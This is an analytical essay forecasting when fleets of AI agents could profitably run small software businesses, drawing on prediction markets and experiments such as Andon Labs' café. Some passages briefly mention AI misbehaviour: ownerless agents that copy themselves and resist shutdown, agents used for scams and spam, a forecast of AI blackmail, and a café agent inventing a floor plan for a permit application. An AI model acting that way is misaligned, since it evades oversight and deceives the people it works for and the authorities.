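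An agent without an owner is at a particular disadvantage in selling small software products. An agent with an owner can accept cards, open advertising accounts and use the owner's reputation, while one without an owner can't easily do any of these and still pays similar prices for models and domains. The agents in public logs have failed mostly for lack of customers, and customers are harder to find without an owner.

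Ownerless agents would have one advantage because they don't need to make a profit for anyone. An operator will probably close a product that only breaks even, but an ownerless agent could keep it running. If free entry drives profits in a market to zero, some ownerless agents might outlast owned ones with the same costs. Hyperdimensional makes a similar prediction about freelance work, where competition might leave agents with just enough to pay for their computing.

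In response to doubts about profitability, Qu and colleagues argue that an agent would not need to succeed in most markets. It could survive on one narrow kind of work, or on occasional jobs if it saved enough to last between them. They also argue that even a few agents could do serious damage if they were hard to shut down and could copy themselves, as computer viruses have done.

Competition would probably keep ownerless agents rare in legitimate software markets, but it is less likely to keep them out of crime. A scam doesn't need a good reputation or a card account in the agent's own name, and a criminal may value an agent that nobody can trace back to them. The criminal would still want the money, though, and so would favour an agent that only appears ownerless over one that really is.

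An agent can also cause trouble without supporting itself. Someone who gives it $600 could keep it running for weeks or months without a sale, and it could send unwanted email the whole time. The number of such agents may depend more on how many people are willing to pay for them than on what they can earn.

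## When it could happen

A fleet of agents could plausibly launch a hundred paid products in 2027 if somebody funded it. Such a fleet might take years longer to make money, and fleets might take longer still to become common. Forecasts about AI-run businesses often seem to conflict because they refer to different events, so it helps to define each event precisely enough to check whether it has happened.

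### Four events and how to check them

| Event | Test | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Technically possible | After one instruction, agents launch ten paid products and keep at least nine working for 90 days | An evaluator who signs up, pays, complains and cancels as a customer would |
| Done once | After a single human go-ahead, one fleet launches 100 paid products on their own domains within a year | Anyone with the list of domains and a record of what people did |
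| Profitable | Within two years of the go-ahead, that fleet's total receipts exceed its total costs | An accountant with the fleet's bills and payment records |
| Common | In one year, fleets launch at least a tenth of the new subscription products that reach $1,000 a month | A payment company, using its own data |

A "paid product" is one that a stranger can buy, whether or not anyone has. People may do what the law or a company's identity checks require, such as showing a passport, but they may not choose products, repair code or write advertisements. Receipts exclude gifts and token sales. Costs include model use, advertising, refunds and the time of anyone who helps.

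Today's agents may be close to passing the test for "technically possible". The hard part is getting through the 90 days with no person there to notice when an agent breaks a working feature.

Launching 100 products once mostly requires money and a willing operator. At $190.59 per launch, as in the earlier example, the 100 launches would cost $19,059. The operator would first have to raise Cloudflare's default spending cap. A company might launch the products for publicity even if it expected all of them to fail.

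Fleets could also become common before they become profitable, because some people, such as Polsia's customers, already fund AI-run businesses that lose money. A fleet can lose money overall and still have a few products that reach $1,000 a month.

In *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run*, Byrnes asks about a far bigger change, in which autonomous AIs start and run nearly every company. Byrnes uses the question to highlight a disagreement over whether AI will stay under human control. Fleets could meet the test for "common" even if every one had a human owner.

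### Existing forecasts

Most published forecasts are about related events. The closest is *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about Suleyman's challenge. It asks whether an AI will succeed before 1 January 2030 under the original terms, including the retail platform and the limit of "a few months".

On Manifold, people bet play money on similar questions. *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* gave Suleyman's challenge a deadline of August 2026 and allowed the AI 12 months to earn the money. The AI could hire people as long as it made the final decisions. A smaller version, *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading*, allowed at most $100 of starting money and expired at the end of 2025.

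| Question | Deadline | Date of forecast | Chance | People forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: $1 million from $100,000 | End of 2029 | Early 2025 | 16.3% | 57 |
| Metaculus: the same question | End of 2029 | July 2025 | 17.8% | 58 |
| Metaculus: the same question | End of 2029 | November 2025 | 13% | 64 |
| Manifold: $1 million from $100,000 | August 2026 | April 2025 | 15% | 11 |
| Manifold: $10,000 from $100 | End of 2025 | Mid-December 2025 | 11% | 52 |

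Both Manifold deadlines have passed, and no public account of an agent's earnings meets either question's terms. The Metaculus question is still open, but these forecasts predate nearly all of 2026's progress. Forecasters also disagreed a lot. When the overall Metaculus figure was 17.8%, the range displayed beside it was 8% to 61%.

A forecaster who thinks AI is capable could still give it a low probability of passing Suleyman's challenge. Fortune (2023) described the challenge as a way to measure whether an AI can set goals, plan and carry out complex tasks, but an AI that did all of this well could still fail because other sellers did it equally well. Multiplying money by ten is also much harder than covering costs, so a fleet could pass the profit test and still fail Suleyman's.

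Metaculus forecasters seem to think that earning money is harder for AI than talking. In October 2025 they gave a computer an 85% chance of passing the Turing test by 2029, under the terms of a public bet (Barnett 2020, *By 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test*), and gave the $1 million challenge 13%. They also put an 80% chance on there being a report, by the end of 2028, of an AI system blackmailing someone for more than $1,000.

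The rules of the $10,000 question exclude activities, such as gambling, in which it is easy to run many agents and have a few earn a lot by luck. This is a problem for anyone who wants to bet on fleets, because a fleet that launches a thousand products and profits from three is close to that description. A better rule would count the costs of all the failures, as the profit test does.

Business leaders have mostly made predictions about single large companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he and other technology executives had a betting pool on the year the first one-person company worth $1 billion would appear, according to Fortune (2024). Thinkers360's *2026 Predictions for Agentic AI* reports that the analyst Douglas Laney expects that by 2028 a billion-dollar company will be run almost entirely by agents. In November 2026, the head of a business network thought the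 first billionaire who works alone could appear within five years, according to EconoTimes' *Business Network International Chief Says AI Could Help Solo Firms* (2026).

None of these would show that a fleet works, since a company like Polsia could become that valuable by selling AI-run businesses to other people.

The boldest dated forecast comes from Masad (2026), the chief executive of Replit, which sells AI coding tools. In *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company*, Masad predicts that every Fortune 500 company will be "self-driving" by the end of 2030. People in such a company would still set the goals, exercise judgment and remain accountable, so it could meet Masad's definition without dismissing anyone. The article also launches a Replit product for businesses. Metaculus forecasters gave August 2053 as the date when an AI chief executive would openly run a company above a certain market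 value.

Some leaders date the singularity, an even vaguer event that nobody could verify from a company's accounts. It is the point at which AI drives change faster than people can follow. Stripe's founders told investors that the world had entered it on 1 January 2026. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, places humanity only in the foothills of the singularity.

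### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2023, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman predicted that AI would create and sell products autonomously within two years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*. In 2025, an AI agent was choosing, pricing and selling goods in Anthropic's office, but it lost money and had help from people. Whether the prediction came true depends on how much human help an "autonomous" agent can have.

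*Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) reviewed three other predictions for 2025 and concluded that none had come true. Elon Musk had expected chatbots to become smarter than humans, Altman had expected fully autonomous AIs to enter the workforce, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected AI to write 90% of all software code by the end of the year.

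Amodei's figure later came true at Anthropic. Claude was writing 80% of the company's code by mid-2026, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), and more than 90% in September, according to Infobae's report on a securities filing. The forecast was less than a year late for this one AI company, whose code is only a small part of all software.

Forecasts about mathematics have been too cautious. In November 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Eleven months later, according to Kahn, OpenAI released 722 papers that an AI model had generated on more than 370 open problems, including some of the most famous in mathematics.

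Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, made predictions about both kinds of work. In January 2026, Cotra put the chance that AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests by the end of the year at about 80%, and a wedding for 100 at 20%. Cotra scored these and other predictions in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI was well ahead of the forecast in mathematics, and by early March the prediction for the length of software tasks AI could complete had looked too low. But Cotra found no documented case of an AI organising such a birthday party, and considered the wedding clearly out of reach despite obvious demand for the service.

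Organising a wedding is in some ways like running a small business. An agent would have to stay within a budget for months, bargain with suppliers and deal with people who change their minds. If agents still can't do that for a paying couple, they probably can't manage a hundred products without help.

Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too optimistic about nearly every benchmark but much too pessimistic about revenue. Cotra expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning about $17 billion a year by that December. The actual figure was $30.5 billion, according to Planned Obsolescence. Commercial success can therefore arrive sooner than forecasters expect. However, those companies had human staff and sold to customers who already wanted AI, which is easier than having an agent find buyers for an unknown invoicing tool.

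### Why longer tasks do not give a date

By November 2026, the best agents could finish software tasks that take a person about a work week. Wiblin reports that this length had been doubling every four months since mid-2024. If it kept doing so, agents would reach tasks that take a person a work year, or about 50 weeks, roughly 23 months later, in autumn 2028. This projection covers only software tasks, so it doesn't establish when an agent could run a business for a year.

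However, the trend depends on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that, on large software tasks whose results are easy to verify, agents can handle jobs about 20 times longer than METR's usual tests suggest. The author had expected them to be only about four times longer. On tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, the jobs agents can handle are shorter than METR's tests suggest. It is fairly easy to verify that an invoicing tool works, but an agent may need months to find out whether it chose the right product.

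Repeated attempts do not always help either. Wiblin describes a METR rule of thumb that, among tasks on which an agent has a 50% chance of success, the agent always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. A fleet can retry the tasks that sometimes succeed, but if its agents can never find customers, every product will fail no matter how many the fleet launches.

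The larger problem is that a fleet can't be profitable until several conditions are all met, so the earliest date depends on whichever is met last. Suppose that agents become capable enough in 2027, payment companies make it practical to open hundreds of accounts in 2028, and agents learn to find customers cheaply in 2031. The fleet would become profitable in 2031 at the earliest, even if agents became capable enough a year sooner.

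The same reasoning applies to probabilities. As an invented example, suppose there is a 95% chance that agents are capable enough by the end of 2028, an 80% chance that they can get the accounts they need, and a 40% chance that they can find customers at a profit. If the three are independent, the chance of all three is 30%. If agents were certain to be capable enough, it would rise only to 32%, while raising the chance of finding customers at a profit to 60% would increase it to 46%.

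The conditions are probably not independent, because a better model might also be better at finding customers. But with these numbers, the chance that all three are met can't exceed 40%, however closely they are linked.

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a job that do not get faster limit the total gain. If a launch takes 40 hours of building and 10 hours of other human work, making the building instant makes the launch only five times faster. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, applies a similar idea to the whole economy. He expects AI to expose many such slow points, especially where digital work meets the physical world.

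Even a successful fleet takes time to recover its costs, however fast it works, because subscribers pay month by month. If 20% of launches succeed, and costs and the 8% churn match the earlier example, the average launch recovers its $190.59 in its 18th month. A fleet that spread 100 such launches evenly over 2027 would break even in December 2028, just in time to pass the profit test.

A higher success rate would help launches break even much sooner. If 40% of launches succeeded, the average launch would recover its cost in its sixth month. Annual plans would also bring money in earlier, though customers may hesitate to pay a year in advance for a product with no reviews.

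### Why it could be soon

Only one operator has to succeed for a profitable fleet to exist. If 1,000 operators tried in the same year, each with an independent 0.5% chance, there would be a 99.3% chance that at least one succeeded. In practice their chances would be correlated, because many would use the same models and advertise in the same places, though they would also try different customers, prices and kinds of product. The average results of AI-run businesses are therefore a poor guide to how well the best operator would do.

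Several companies are already trying to remove people from businesses. Y Combinator's *Rocketable* describes a plan to run software companies with no human employees, and claims that current models are intelligent enough for most of the work. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* advertises jobs building "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and predicts that by 2027 models will be useful without special software around them. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that the danger to established companies comes from new ones that "basically have no humans in them at all".

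Institutions may also adapt faster than sceptics expect. Before April 2026, agents had no standard way to open a hosting account and buy a domain, and now they do. Fortune reports that an AI-managed café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, with Andon Labs as the staff's legal employer. A person or company could likewise take legal responsibility for a fleet and leave its management to agents.

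New businesses do not seem to be running out of customers yet. Stripe told Kahn that 50% more businesses signed up in 2026 than a year earlier. The median newcomer was earning 50% more than the previous year's median newcomer had at the same stage. If cheap software had already filled the market, the median would probably have fallen as numbers rose. However, people still run most of these businesses, and Stripe has a commercial reason to publicise their success.

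AI progress could also accelerate. Clark gives about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to train its own successor without human help, and 30% for 2027. In the same essay, Clark expects AI-run companies to start trading with one another and says fully autonomous corporations may eventually follow, but gives no date for them.

Fleets might produce the training data that agents now lack. Wiblin argues that AI improves fastest where it gets quick, clear feedback, and a single business provides very little. A platform with thousands of businesses can record which products, prices and messages led to sales. If that data is enough to train agents to choose products well, the slowest condition could improve quickly.

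### Why it could take much longer

Wiblin considers agents' weakness at running businesses the only major evidence from 2026 that made AI progress look slower. He calls this kind of work "messy", meaning that the goal is open-ended, the choices are countless and the results may take months to appear. On AA-Briefcase, a test made up of a month's work in areas such as product management, the best model fully completed about 3% of tasks.

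The Stockholm café and a shop in San Francisco, also run by Andon Labs, are examples of this. The café's agent got electricity and broadband, hired two baristas and usually placed the food orders. It also made up a floor plan for a permit application and bought 120 eggs, although the café couldn't cook them. In its first two months the café sold $10,378 of coffee and pastries, while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

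These losses don't show that a software fleet would lose money, because online products have no rent and many cafés run by people also fail. The shop's agent handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term strategic planning. That finding is more relevant, because a fleet's operator has delegated the choice of every product and so depends on the agent's strategy.

Better models might not make the fleet profitable, even if they fix its strategy, because rivals and customers would have the same models. If new competitors can enter freely and keep driving profits down to nothing, most operators would get no closer to making a profit as models improved.

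This argument applies to profit, and to any growth in the number of fleets that depends on profit. It gives no reason to expect a long delay before somebody launches 100 products, or before agents can keep ten running.

### What would change the date, and the signs to watch

A few decisions by large companies could make fleets profitable sooner. Stripe could let a verified owner open accounts for hundreds of products automatically. AI assistants could start choosing software for their users on price and quality, which would help products with no reputation. Stricter rules would delay profitable fleets. ICANN may restrict bulk registration by new accounts from about 2028, and a large fraud involving an AI fleet could persuade payment companies to tighten their rules much sooner.

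| Sign | Sooner if | Later if |
|---|---|---|
| Andon Labs' shop and café | They make a steady profit after rent and wages | They keep losing money with newer models |
| Skyfall's acquired businesses | Skyfall publishes profits in dollars, and growth continues | Growth stops after the first easy improvements |
| Polsia's income | Much more than 4% comes from its customers' businesses | It still comes mostly from fees and advertising budgets |
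| New businesses on Stripe | Median revenue keeps rising as more businesses join | Median revenue falls as more businesses join |
| Business platforms | They launch fleets of their own | They keep selling subscriptions to founders |

Wiblin says a profit at Andon Labs' shops would be strong evidence that AI is close to doing entire jobs. It would be a little weaker as evidence about fleets of small software products, because a new website doesn't get passing customers the way a shop on a busy street does.

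Skyfall's results should come first. *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Skyfall promised to document its experiment publicly, including any failures. The six months it allowed for doubling a business's revenue should end around March 2027. Even if the experiment succeeds, it would not show whether agents can find a new product's first customers.

Some popular statistics are poor signs of when this could happen. Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis which found that one-person firms have increased by 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms has stayed roughly flat. This suggests that AI helps people work alone, but a person still chooses what each of those firms sells. Counts of AI-created businesses, such as NanoCorp's, are even poorer signs.

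An operator with a profitable fleet would have good reason to keep quiet, since publicity would attract competitors. The public might learn of the first profitable fleet months or years late. Business platforms would find it harder to hide one. They already have the agents, the accounts and data on thousands of launches, so they would be among the first to know if fleets became profitable. They could then stop selling the opportunity to others.
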